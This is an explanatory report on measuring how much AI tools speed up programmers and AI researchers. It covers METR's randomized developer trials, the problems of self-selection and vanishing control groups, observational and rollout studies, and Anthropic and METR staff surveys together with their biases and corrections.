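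AI may have felt faster because it made the work easier. Some developers in METR's trial said that tasks took less effort with AI, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. One participant later wrote that AI made repetitive jobs more engaging, because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game. Looking back, the participant realised they had lost a lot of time to the AI's mistakes, whereas on the tasks without AI they had simply written the code.

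### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, noting what developers were doing to within about ten seconds. They analysed 84 of those hours after removing faulty recordings and tasks where developers had broken the rules. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead wrote prompts, waited for the AI and checked its output. Waiting took about 4% of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9%. They also spent slightly more time idle.

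The researchers then considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown:

| Evidence | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Supports the explanation | Developers were too optimistic about AI and so overused it; they knew their projects very well; the projects were large and complex; AI was unreliable; AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects |
| Unclear | The study itself encouraged overuse of AI; the tasks were unrepresentative; AI led developers to do more than a task required; developers chose the order of their tasks; heavy AI users stayed away from the study; developers traded speed for ease; first versions of the code were worse with AI; developers used AI badly; the AI took too long to respond; Cursor did not get the best out of the models |
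| Against the explanation | The editor was unfamiliar; developers cheated or barely used AI; they left tasks unfinished; the measure of time was flawed; the statistical method was flawed; the models were out of date |

The AI's suggestions were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of them, so they spent time prompting for and reading a lot of code that they then threw away. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and solving it by hand. 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted.

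The developers' expertise also left less for AI to improve. AI slowed them down more on kinds of task they had done often than on unfamiliar ones. One developer, using a programming feature for the first time, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. But on familiar code, developers knew things that nobody had written down, such as that an odd-looking line was there to support an old version of the program, and one said the AI behaved like a new contributor to the project.

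These explanations are less certain than the slowdown itself. Splitting the 246 tasks into groups leaves few in each, and with 21 explanations tested, some may look right by chance.

### Objections to the trial

The trial had only 16 developers, a small sample, but it randomly assigned their 246 tasks, rather than the developers, to be done with or without AI. Every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers cannot account for the result. Twelve of the 16 were slower with AI.

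The small number of developers matters more when applying the result to other people. When Becker and colleagues also treated the developers as a random sample, one method gave a somewhat wider confidence interval. The original interval started at a 2% slowdown, so it would only have to widen slightly to include no slowdown. The gap between what developers believed and what was measured is more certain, because even a 2% slowdown would be far from the 20% saving they thought they had made.

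Another common objection is that the developers hadn't learned to use the tools. Nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor before, and METR's training was part of a 30-minute call. Still, developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference.

The evidence that practice helps came mainly from one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who was faster with AI. After publication, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told the researchers that they had misreported their own experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. Including both developers reduced the estimated time saving for people with more than 50 hours of experience from about 25% to about zero. Two people are too few to show whether hundreds of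 hours of practice would help. Practice could also increase the measured speedup by making people who rely on AI slower without it.

Developers may have spent some of the extra time doing extra work. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time when they could use AI, although a difference that large could be due to chance, and longer code isn't necessarily better. But the developers who said AI led them to do more than each task required slowed down less than the others, when they should have slowed down most if extra work were the cause.

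The participant who found AI more engaging also wondered whether the result was bad luck. One task with AI took this developer over four hours instead of the expected 30 minutes, and might have taken even longer without AI. But the developer had both overestimated and underestimated tasks, with and without AI, and decided to trust the average over all of them. This account supports several of METR's explanations for the slowdown. The AI kept breaking the project's conventions when it wrote tests, even with many examples in neighbouring folders, and kept adding a constant that was not in the official specification. The developer doubted that inexperience explained much of the slowdown, because Cursor's agent was not hard to learn.

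Critics also point out that most programming isn't done by experts on mature projects with strict standards. Becker and colleagues agree, and say their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The earlier trials tested work closer to that. The 19% slowdown is evidence about one demanding kind of programming, so it doesn't contradict the finding that freelancers wrote a simple web server faster with Copilot.

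### Why the result describes early 2025

The developers did most of their tasks in February and March 2025, and newer models were available by the time METR published the results. The developers mostly worked alongside the AI in an editor and checked its changes. Even then, Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that an AI agent working alone with Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution, but tended to leave out documentation and tests. They warned that AI might soon speed up developers like these.

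During 2025, open-source developers increasingly used agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can carry out a whole task from a written request while the developer works on another. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but selection effects in its second trial meant it couldn't measure how much more. The 19% slowdown was measured with tools that developers have since replaced, so it doesn't show that current tools slow programmers down.

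### From software maintenance to AI research

METR told the developers that it wanted to find out when AI might greatly speed up AI research and development. It looked for participants in machine-learning communities and preferred projects relevant to AI. But the trial covered only programming tasks. It left out reviewing other people's code, discussing designs, and the work that distinguishes research from maintenance, such as choosing which idea to test and interpreting results.

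Some engineering at an AI lab resembles the work in METR's trial. Staff maintain large, complicated training systems and know many things about them that nobody has written down, so the AI tools of early 2025 may have slowed them down too. But researchers also write many short programs that each run a single experiment. This code is new and doesn't have to meet the standards of a ten-year-old project, so AI could have helped researchers write it faster even then.

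The trials also measured only coding, which is just part of the job. If coding is half of a 40-hour project, as in the earlier example of Amdahl's law, the time saving found by Peng and colleagues would cut the coding from 20 hours to under 9 and make the whole project 1.39 times as fast. Google's estimate would make it 1.12 times as fast, and METR's would make it 0.91 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's formula, with his main exponents and no extra computing power, these early tools would make overall AI progress somewhere between 3% slower and 13% faster, which is far from a doubling.

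That calculation, like Amdahl's law, leaves out any benefit from changing what researchers do. METR's trial could not measure that benefit because the tasks were fixed before they were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

A trial of research would be harder to run than a trial of coding. A research project can take weeks, so each participant could complete only a few. Researchers may spend much of that time waiting for experiments to run, with or without AI. It is also hard to say when a project is finished or how much it was worth, because an experiment that rules out a bad idea can be as useful as one that works.

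*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (April 2026) discussed research in which AI agents do much of the work. To suggest how much faster research might become, it still relied on evidence from other fields: the 2022 Copilot experiment and a 14% productivity gain among customer-support staff. It acknowledged that neither measured AI-assisted research directly, and proposed controlled evaluations that would.

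## Why have such trials become hard to run?

In August 2025, METR began a second trial of how newer AI tools affected experienced developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the 16 developers from the first trial came back, and METR recruited 47 more from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The 57 developers contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. As in the first trial, they wrote down each task before it was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI.

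The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These savings correspond to multipliers of 1.22 and 1.04. Both intervals include zero, so the results alone don't show that AI helped. METR thought AI probably did help, and by more than these figures suggest, but considered the data too unreliable to show how much.

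AI had slowed developers down by 19% in the first trial. Better tools may not fully explain such a large change in under a year, because six of the original developers were missing from the second trial, METR had cut the pay, and many participants had become choosier about which tasks to submit.

### Missing developers and missing tasks

As coding agents spread during 2025, more developers told METR that they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour and on tasks they chose themselves. METR's trial therefore lost the developers who expected the most from AI.

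Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR in a survey that they had withheld tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts the time for 60 of them by 5% and for the other 40 by 60%. With AI, all the work takes 60 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.4 = 73 hours, a saving of 27%. If the developer withholds the 40 tasks from the trial, it measures a saving of 5%, which is correct for the remaining 60 tasks but far too low for the developer's whole job. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would only narrow the confidence interval around 5%.

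If a better model then cuts the time for the 40 withheld tasks by 90%, the true saving rises to 39%, but the trial still measures 5%.

The bias in METR's data was probably less severe, because at least half the developers did not report withholding tasks. If 40% of developers in the example withheld their 40 tasks and the rest submitted everything, the trial would measure a saving of 21%. METR notes that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. But the developers missing from the trial are probably the most active users of AI, and the 21% doesn't account for people who refused to join.

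Lower pay probably made the problem worse. METR paid $150 an hour in the first trial and $50 in the second. It thinks developers' higher expectations of AI were the main reason they held back, but it cut pay at the same time, so it can't separate the two effects.

### Unfinished tasks and overlapping hours

If developers withhold tasks before random assignment, the comparison of the remaining tasks is still fair. But some developers also left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI, which undermined that comparison. One completed none of their no-AI tasks.

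For example, suppose two similar sets of four tasks would take 1, 2, 3 and 10 hours by hand, and AI halves the time each task takes. The average is 4 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. If the developer gives up on the 10-hour task when AI is forbidden, the average without AI also falls to 2 hours, and the measured saving disappears. Adjusting for developers' forecasts, as METR did in the first trial, would correct this only if the developers had foreseen which tasks would take longest.

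Working hours became harder to count because developers often started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited. Suppose two tasks would take 90 minutes each without AI, and a developer with two agents finishes both in the same hour. The developer has worked three times as fast, but if they record an hour for each task, the measured speedup is only 1.5 times.

In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), the staff member with the largest time saving ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running more agents may not have caused the larger saving, but METR warned that trials where people do one task at a time could miss part of the benefit.

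Developers also told METR that the quality of their work, including how much documentation and testing they added, differed with and without AI. As a result, developers did not always produce the same thing in the two groups of tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this kind of trial as "now unreliable".

### The disappearing control group

A human-only control group works without AI, so it gives up more output as AI improves. Suppose a company withholds AI from a random half of its staff for a month. If AI makes people 1.1 times as productive, the company loses about 5% of the output it would have had with everyone using AI. The loss rises to 25% if AI makes them twice as productive, and to about 38% if it makes them four times as productive.

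Even if a company accepts that drawback, taking AI away can itself disrupt people's work. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who lost access to AI after using it for about ten minutes did worse and gave up more often than people who had never used it.

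Professional programmers may cope better without AI, since they have years of practice and the tasks in these trials were unlike software development. But if they also struggle after losing AI, the measured speedup will be too large, while withheld tasks make it too small. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel.

### METR's alternative designs

METR suggested running shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. A developer who won't give up AI for half of a long study might give it up for a few days, so fewer people and tasks should be missing from the data. But each person can complete fewer tasks, and people may still be adjusting to working without AI. Long projects, where AI might help or hinder in different ways, wouldn't fit in such a short experiment.

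Another option is to give everyone the same fixed task, as Peng and colleagues did when they asked developers to write a web server. Developers then can't withhold the tasks where AI helps most. But the result depends on which task the researchers choose, and on an unfamiliar task developers can't draw on knowledge of their own project, which was one of the likely reasons for the slowdown in METR's first trial. Developers can still refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI.

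Researchers could instead randomise by developer, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce the bias from which tasks developers submit, but METR expects it to worsen the bias from which developers take part, since people who dislike giving up AI for half their tasks will dislike giving it up for all of them.

Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI also makes the estimate less precise, because differences in skill between the two groups can affect the result. Suppose 57 developers are split into groups of 28 and 29, and their times on comparable work have a standard deviation of half the average. The 95% confidence interval would then extend about 26 percentage points either side of the estimate, so a true saving of 20% could easily look like no saving.

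METR also plans to use observational data, which come from people's ordinary work and don't require anyone to stop using AI. The time the work would have taken without AI then has to be estimated. In METR's study of Claude Code transcripts, a language model made these estimates. They typically differed by a factor of two or three from 34 estimates that METR staff made as a check. That is accurate enough to distinguish a tenfold time saving from none, but not to detect a saving of 20%.

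The research group Epoch AI used a similar method to study 41 core contributors to the public repository for OpenAI's Codex. For each day a contributor was active, language models estimated how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimate exceeded 24 hours on 8% of those days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

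### Bans, outages and staggered roll-outs

Sometimes an outside event takes AI away from people who would never have volunteered to give it up. In April 2023, Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, and the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky studied how this affected the work of Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that they found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of that work, though less experienced users improved.

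This is weak evidence about ChatGPT's effect on its users. As *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out, the ban was short, some developers may not have used ChatGPT before it, and others may have got around it with a virtual private network. If a fifth of developers relied on ChatGPT and half of those evaded the ban, a 20% loss of output among the other half would lower average output across all developers by only 2%.

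An outage at an AI company would now disrupt far more programming, but developers could switch to a rival's model or catch up on meetings until the service returned. Their output during the outage would reflect how well they handle an interruption, so it wouldn't measure how fast they would work without AI in the long run.

Staggered roll-outs last longer than these trials. Suppose a company completes 100 pull requests a month before it adopts an AI tool and 130 afterwards, while a similar company without the tool goes from 100 to 110 over the same period. The first company gained 30 and the second gained 10, so the estimated effect of the tool is 20 pull requests a month. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the tool, both companies would have followed the same trend.

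That assumption fails if companies adopt AI when their work is already speeding up. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) addresses this by comparing open-source projects that adopted coding agents with others that had similar histories up to that point, though the data don't show how heavily each project used the agents. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) instead uses the date of each firm's first scheduled contract review with GitHub after Copilot's launch. The review prompted some firms to adopt Copilot, and its date probably had little to do with how well the firm was doing. The paper studies employment, but researchers could use the same dates to study output.

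*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) warns that a standard way of analysing staggered roll-outs can give biased results when a tool's effect changes over time. The method partly compares later adopters with earlier ones, so if the earlier adopters are still getting faster as they learn the tool, the later adopters' gains look too small.

Better methods avoid this problem, but the findings still vary widely. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites studies of public code that found anything from no effect to 40% more completed pull requests, as well as large early gains that faded within months. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity but that the gains did not fully carry through to software output. At firms using agents, code reviews took longer and more code needed revision.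 Studies may therefore disagree partly because they measure different stages of the work.

These comparisons also depend on some firms or developers not having AI yet. Once nearly everyone has adopted it, the few who haven't are probably unusual, so they make a poor control group.

### Comparing one model with another

Researchers can still randomise which AI people use. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so METR estimates a speedup of 1.8 times.

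This design solves several problems of the second trial because participants all have AI, don't choose the task, and have no second task to work on while they wait. The work is also closer to AI research than most software maintenance is.

But the 1.8 figure comes from a single task with an unusually clear score. The newer model's advantage may be smaller in parts of research that are harder to score, such as choosing a promising question.

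Measuring the time needed to match a result can also magnify a small difference. Suppose people with the old model cut a script's running time by 48% after four hours and by 50% after eight. If people with the new model cut it by 50% after four hours, they are twice as fast by this measure, although their four-hour result is only two percentage points better.

The pilot also doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Fable 5 would make people 1.8 times as fast as working by hand if Opus 4.6 gave no speedup on this task, but about 3.6 times as fast if Opus 4.6 already doubled their speed. Earlier trials don't establish Opus 4.6's speedup, because they tested weaker tools on different tasks.

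A lab could run a similar comparison on its real work by randomly choosing which teams get a new model first. If the new model made people 1.3 times as productive as the old one, making half the staff wait a month would reduce that month's output by about 12%, about half the loss from withholding AI that doubles productivity. The lab could also randomise how many agents each person may run, or allow AI to write code but not to design experiments. But teams in the same lab share code and results, so those with less AI would benefit from the others' faster work, and the comparison would underestimate the speedup.

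## How far can researchers' own estimates be trusted?

Surveys avoid the main problem with METR's second trial, because people can say how much AI helps them without giving it up. Anthropic has surveyed its staff several times since August 2025. At first they typically estimated that AI made them 1.5 times as productive, and by March 2026 the typical estimate was about 4 times. Staff informally reported about 12 times that autumn. These figures don't form a single trend, because different groups answered different questions.

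### Anthropic's staff surveys

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. For a year earlier, they estimated 28% and 20%, but they gave both sets of answers at the same time, so the earlier figures depend on memory.

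Staff also estimated that they would never have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it. This included data dashboards, documentation and small repairs to untidy code. If all these percentages refer to output, someone who used to produce 100 units of work now produces 150. Claude helped with 59% of that, or about 89 units, and 27% of those 89, or about 24 units, are extra work. The person would have done the other 126 of the 150 units anyway, so the gain on that work is only 26%. Whether the real gain is closer to 26% or 50% depends on how much the extra work is worth.

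People's experiences also varied widely. For most kinds of task, staff reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. But some spent much more time on tasks with Claude, often because they had to fix its code or understand code they hadn't written.

Anthropic's next surveys were much smaller and appeared in its system cards, the reports it publishes on the abilities and risks of new models. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, it surveyed fewer than 20 people. The forum user wunan quotes a comment that gives the results as a median of 2x and a mean of over 3x among "power users". The commenter suspected these figures were too high.

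For Claude Opus 4.6, 16 staff members estimated gains ranging from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% (2x) and a mean of 152% (about 2.5x). A few very high answers can pull up the mean of such a small group. If all 16 gave a figure, leaving out one answer of 700% would cut the mean to about 115%.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much output as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, but found it plausible that many of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

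The model's system card, also from Anthropic, gives a geometric mean of about 4x and describes the spread of answers as wide. A geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of *n* answers, and very high answers raise it less than they raise an ordinary mean. If three people answer 1x, 4x and 16x, the ordinary mean is 7x, but the median and the geometric mean are both 4x.

The 12x figure for autumn 2026 is much harder to interpret. Cotra describes it as informal self-reports from staff about Anthropic's internal models, but doesn't say how many people responded, what they were asked, or what kind of average was used.

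| Date | Respondents | AI used | Reported multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Claude models of the time | 1.5 (average) |
| Late 2025 | Under 20, figures for power users | Opus 4.5 | 2 (median), over 3 (mean) |
| Early 2026 | 16 staff | Opus 4.6 | 2 (median), 2.5 (mean) |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff | Mythos Preview | About 4 (median and geometric mean) |
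| Autumn 2026 | Not published | Internal models | About 12 (type of average not published) |

Comparing rows can easily mislead. The 4 for Mythos Preview is a geometric mean and the 2.5 for Opus 4.6 is an ordinary mean, so their ratio of 1.6 is not a sound estimate of how much more productive staff were with Mythos Preview. The ratio of the medians is 2, but the medians come from different groups, one of 130 people and one of 16, so some of the difference may come from who answered.

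Another survey from autumn 2026 gives a reason to be cautious about the 12x. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked about tasks well suited to AI. Of Anthropic staff, 59% said such a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. So about four in ten Anthropic staff did not report even a fourfold speedup on these tasks. The survey result and the 12x could still both be accurate, because the survey covered Anthropic staff in general, while the 12x may come from a few researchers with the best internal tools.

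### METR's survey of technical workers

METR ran a more detailed survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked about the value gain from AI in three ways:

- how long respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them
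- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI

The median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question. When METR asked instead how much faster AI made respondents' tasks, the median was 3x. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the others, because people use AI for extra low-value tasks, but was surprised that the gap wasn't larger.

METR found a meaningful discrepancy between two questions about value that should have produced consistent answers. Someone who would have needed two months to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced about half its value in one month. The question about copies, which asks for parallel labour acceleration, should have produced the highest answers, but it didn't clearly do so. The wording of a question can apparently change the result considerably, even when everyone is trying to estimate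 nearly the same thing.

METR also asked about other years. The median respondent estimated a value gain of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. METR points out that the 1.3x matches what developers in its early-2025 trial believed about AI's effect on their speed. Since AI slowed those developers down, the match only shows that people's beliefs about that period are consistent.

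### Checks on the answers

METR looked for careless or contradictory responses, such as people who claimed more experience with AI agents than with AI tools of any kind, or whose working time added up to far more than 100%. It removed 10 of 359 people because their answers had many such problems. Among the rest, the three measures of value were moderately correlated. These checks can catch people who answer at random, but someone who believes AI has tripled their output when it has only doubled it would pass them all.

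METR also asked how much pay respondents would give up to keep AI for a month, and the median was 29% of salary. This seems roughly consistent with a large gain, but METR considers it weak evidence. The answers varied enormously, and the salaries were a language model's estimates based on each person's employer and location. Employees also don't receive most of the value of their extra output, so even someone who produces twice as much with AI may not be willing to pay much for it.

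The respondents were not a random sample. METR found them through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. When so few people respond, small differences in willingness to answer can distort the result. Suppose half of a profession gains 1.2x from AI and the other half gains 2x. If 1% of the first half and 3% of the second half respond, three quarters of the answers will be 2x.

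METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group in the survey. They know about the developers who wrongly thought AI had made them faster, so they may have corrected their own estimates, perhaps by too much. They may also do different work, or have fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR weakly leans towards the view that its staff's answers were more accurate, but it can't confirm this from the survey.

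METR examined the seven people who reported a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of another two because they described AI agents doing things that METR didn't think agents could do. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was better described as more output than as more value. METR had too little information to judge the other two.

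This is a good reason to distrust reports of 10x from early 2026, but a weaker reason to distrust the median, because the most extreme answers in any survey are the most likely to contain large errors. METR also didn't examine the lowest answers in the same way, so it might have missed people who underestimated their gains.

### Why estimates run too high or too low

"Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick, are probably the largest source of overestimates. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the speed gain is 3.9x, even if the website adds little to the research.

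In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic gives them as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so they didn't save four years of an engineer's time.

In its March 2026 poll, Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by asking staff only about projects they would have worked on even without AI. This excludes projects that exist only because of AI, but not extra tasks within other projects. A researcher who would have made three charts by hand may now make 30, and could reasonably report ten times the output.

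Respondents may also interpret a survey question differently than its designers intended, with some thinking about their coding and others about their whole job. An individual also can't easily see how much a gain helps the company, since faster coding may just mean a longer wait for code review.

First impressions of a new model can be misleading too. People quickly notice that a tedious task now takes minutes, but may take longer to notice which other tasks now hold them up. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some Anthropic staff said it had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or different in kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it investigated only positive claims, so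 it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

Researchers' ties to their employer can bias their estimates in either direction. Anthropic sells the models that its staff are judging, and people who choose to work there are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most. But they may also know that a high estimate could affect the company's safety decisions, which gives them a reason to answer cautiously.

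Imagining work without AI also gets harder over time. Someone who last wrote code by hand two years ago has to remember how long it took, and a recent graduate may never have done the job that way. It's unclear which way this biases the answers, because people may forget how quickly they once worked or how much time they lost to problems that AI now solves in seconds.

Researchers may underestimate AI's help for several reasons. They may overlook research they could not have attempted without AI, because they have no earlier version of the task to compare it with. They may also leave out indirect help, such as a colleague's agent fixing a shared tool. METR points out that asking individuals how much AI helps them misses changes in how a company is organised and research that AI does on its own. These omissions become more serious as agents do more work without supervision.

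### Correcting for the error

Developers in METR's early-2025 trial thought their tasks took 80% as long with AI as without it, but the tasks actually took 119% as long. There are at least two ways to adjust a later survey for this gap. In Anthropic's poll, for example, the figure to adjust is 4x, which means tasks taking 25% as long.

One correction is to add the gap of 39 percentage points. Tasks would then take 64% as long as they would without AI, for a multiplier of about 1.6. The other is to assume that people always underestimate the time by the same ratio, 119 ÷ 80, or about 1.49. Tasks would then take 37% as long, for a multiplier of about 2.7. For the informal 12x, the first method gives 2.1 and the second gives 8.1.

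Neither method is very convincing. The trial involved weaker tools, different people and an unusually demanding kind of programming. In the 2022 Copilot experiment, people who had used the tool underestimated how much it sped them up, so a correction based on that experiment would raise the 4x estimate.

Anthropic had a different objection to applying METR's result to its own staff. In reporting the 2025 survey, it suggested that its staff had learned which tasks to give to Claude. They avoided using it for the kinds of work that had slowed METR's developers down, such as tasks that depended on unwritten knowledge of a project. This may be part of the explanation, but METR's developers could also choose not to use AI on tasks where it was allowed, and they still misjudged how much it helped.

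METR observes that surveys have tended to find larger gains than field experiments. But most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when AI was better, so the difference doesn't prove that surveys exaggerate.

### Asking about hours saved

A survey could ask people how many hours AI saves them instead of asking for a multiplier. Suppose someone who works 40 hours a week says AI saves them seven. The same work would have taken 47 hours without AI, so the speed gain is just under 1.2x. By the same reasoning, a 4x speed gain would save 120 hours in every 40-hour week.

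People who answer in hours can compare their answer with the length of a working week, so they may be less inclined to count a task they would never have spent 100 hours on. But their answer still measures time and doesn't show how much more research gets done.

### METR's criticisms of the Opus 4.6 survey

Anthropic used its 16-person survey mainly to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

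One problem was that the lowest option, "unlikely", covered every chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. METR thought the framing could also push answers downwards. The survey's title mentioned a level in Anthropic's safety policy, the introduction called the survey one of the company's main inputs for ruling that level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

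Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer higher than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed people hard to change their minds, though it had only summaries of the conversations. But when a company questions only the people who gave worrying answers, any corrections will make the results look more reassuring.

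METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but based that view on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Its points about wording and follow-up apply to the question about replacing a researcher, so they don't show that the 2x productivity figure was wrong. Its concerns about the small sample and about how well people can judge AI's effect on their work apply to both the question and the productivity figure.

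Anthropic surveyed 18 people about the strengths and limitations of Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to with three months of improvements to the surrounding software. This time, Anthropic didn't follow up, but it suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had.

### Greenblatt's lower estimate

When Anthropic published the 4x figure in April 2026, Redwood Research's Greenblatt estimated that the company's serial labour acceleration was only about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. Under Greenblatt's formula, 1.55x would make overall AI progress about 18% faster, compared with 75% for a true 4x.

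Greenblatt had tried the model and talked to Anthropic employees, and thought that those who had considered the question in detail would put the acceleration closer to 1.5x than to 4x. Greenblatt also thought that a real 4x would suggest AI was much closer to automating research than it otherwise appeared. A 4x speedup would have cut Greenblatt's median forecast for AI that matches human researchers at AI research from five years away to about two and a half. Greenblatt's 1.55x estimate is still a personal judgement, given with low confidence, and no published dataset supports it.

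Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave a low figure in a February 2026 podcast interview, saying that coding models provided a total speedup of perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. He didn't define "total speedup". If he meant the pace of algorithmic progress, Greenblatt's formula implies a serial labour acceleration of about 1.3x to 1.4x. This is well below the median of 2x staff reported for Opus 4.6 at about the same time, though the two figures may measure different things.

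Both estimates predate the 12x reports and concern earlier models. They give good reason to doubt that AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive in early 2026, but they don't measure how much newer models help those researchers.

### Why surveys are still useful

Despite these criticisms, both METR and Greenblatt want AI companies to run more surveys. Surveys are inexpensive, can cover every kind of work in a lab, and can provide evidence about models that the public can't use. Mythos Preview was one such model, and Greenblatt complained that the 4x figure was almost the only direct public evidence of how much it sped up research.

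Repeated surveys could be informative even if people consistently exaggerate. If everyone overstates their multiplier by 50%, a true rise from 2x to 4x will appear as a rise from 3x to 6x, so the survey will still correctly show that it doubled. However, the exaggeration could easily change as people get used to AI or as the company's incentives change. METR hopes to survey the same people again, partly to compare what they report in 2027 with what they forecast.

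Anthropic has not surveyed staff about every new model. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, it said that the model was less capable than Mythos Preview and that it had not run a new survey. It expected to rely more on direct measurements of how much AI speeds up researchers and research. When METR assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026, it read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 staff, according to Lorica, but combined this evidence with data on computing power, staffing and model performance.

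### What a better survey would ask

METR mainly advises defining the quantity carefully and asking about value instead of speed. To measure serial labour acceleration, a survey could ask, "If your team had no AI but could do everything faster, including thinking and meetings, how much faster would it have to work to be as productive as it is now?" This question states the baseline, covers the whole job, and keeps low-value tasks from inflating the answer. The scenario is hard to imagine, so respondents would need an example and time to think.

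METR recommends asking managers, or staff who study productivity, about the people at their company. They may be better placed to judge how much valuable work a team delivers, and may already decide how much to spend on AI. Greenblatt would most like to hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about AI forecasting, even if they aren't a representative sample. METR also wants a large sample, which would be hard to get from such people alone. A company could survey these well-informed employees and the rest of its staff, then publish the two sets of answers separately. If the well-informed employees said 1.5x and everyone else said 4x, the difference would suggest that many people had answered a different question.

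Companies should also publish the exact question, the number of people who answered, how long they spent on it, and the full range of answers. Greenblatt would prefer an outside organisation to run the same survey at every leading company, which would make the results easier to compare and reduce the employer's influence. METR also recommends using neutral wording, letting people give any percentage when asked about probabilities, and keeping surveys short, since many of its own respondents got tired.

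To tie answers to real choices, METR also suggests asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a month, then actually taking it away from some of them, so that everyone has a reason to answer carefully. It would ask employers the same question, since they receive more of the benefit. It would also ask about other work tools, to check whether respondents put an implausibly high price on everything they use.

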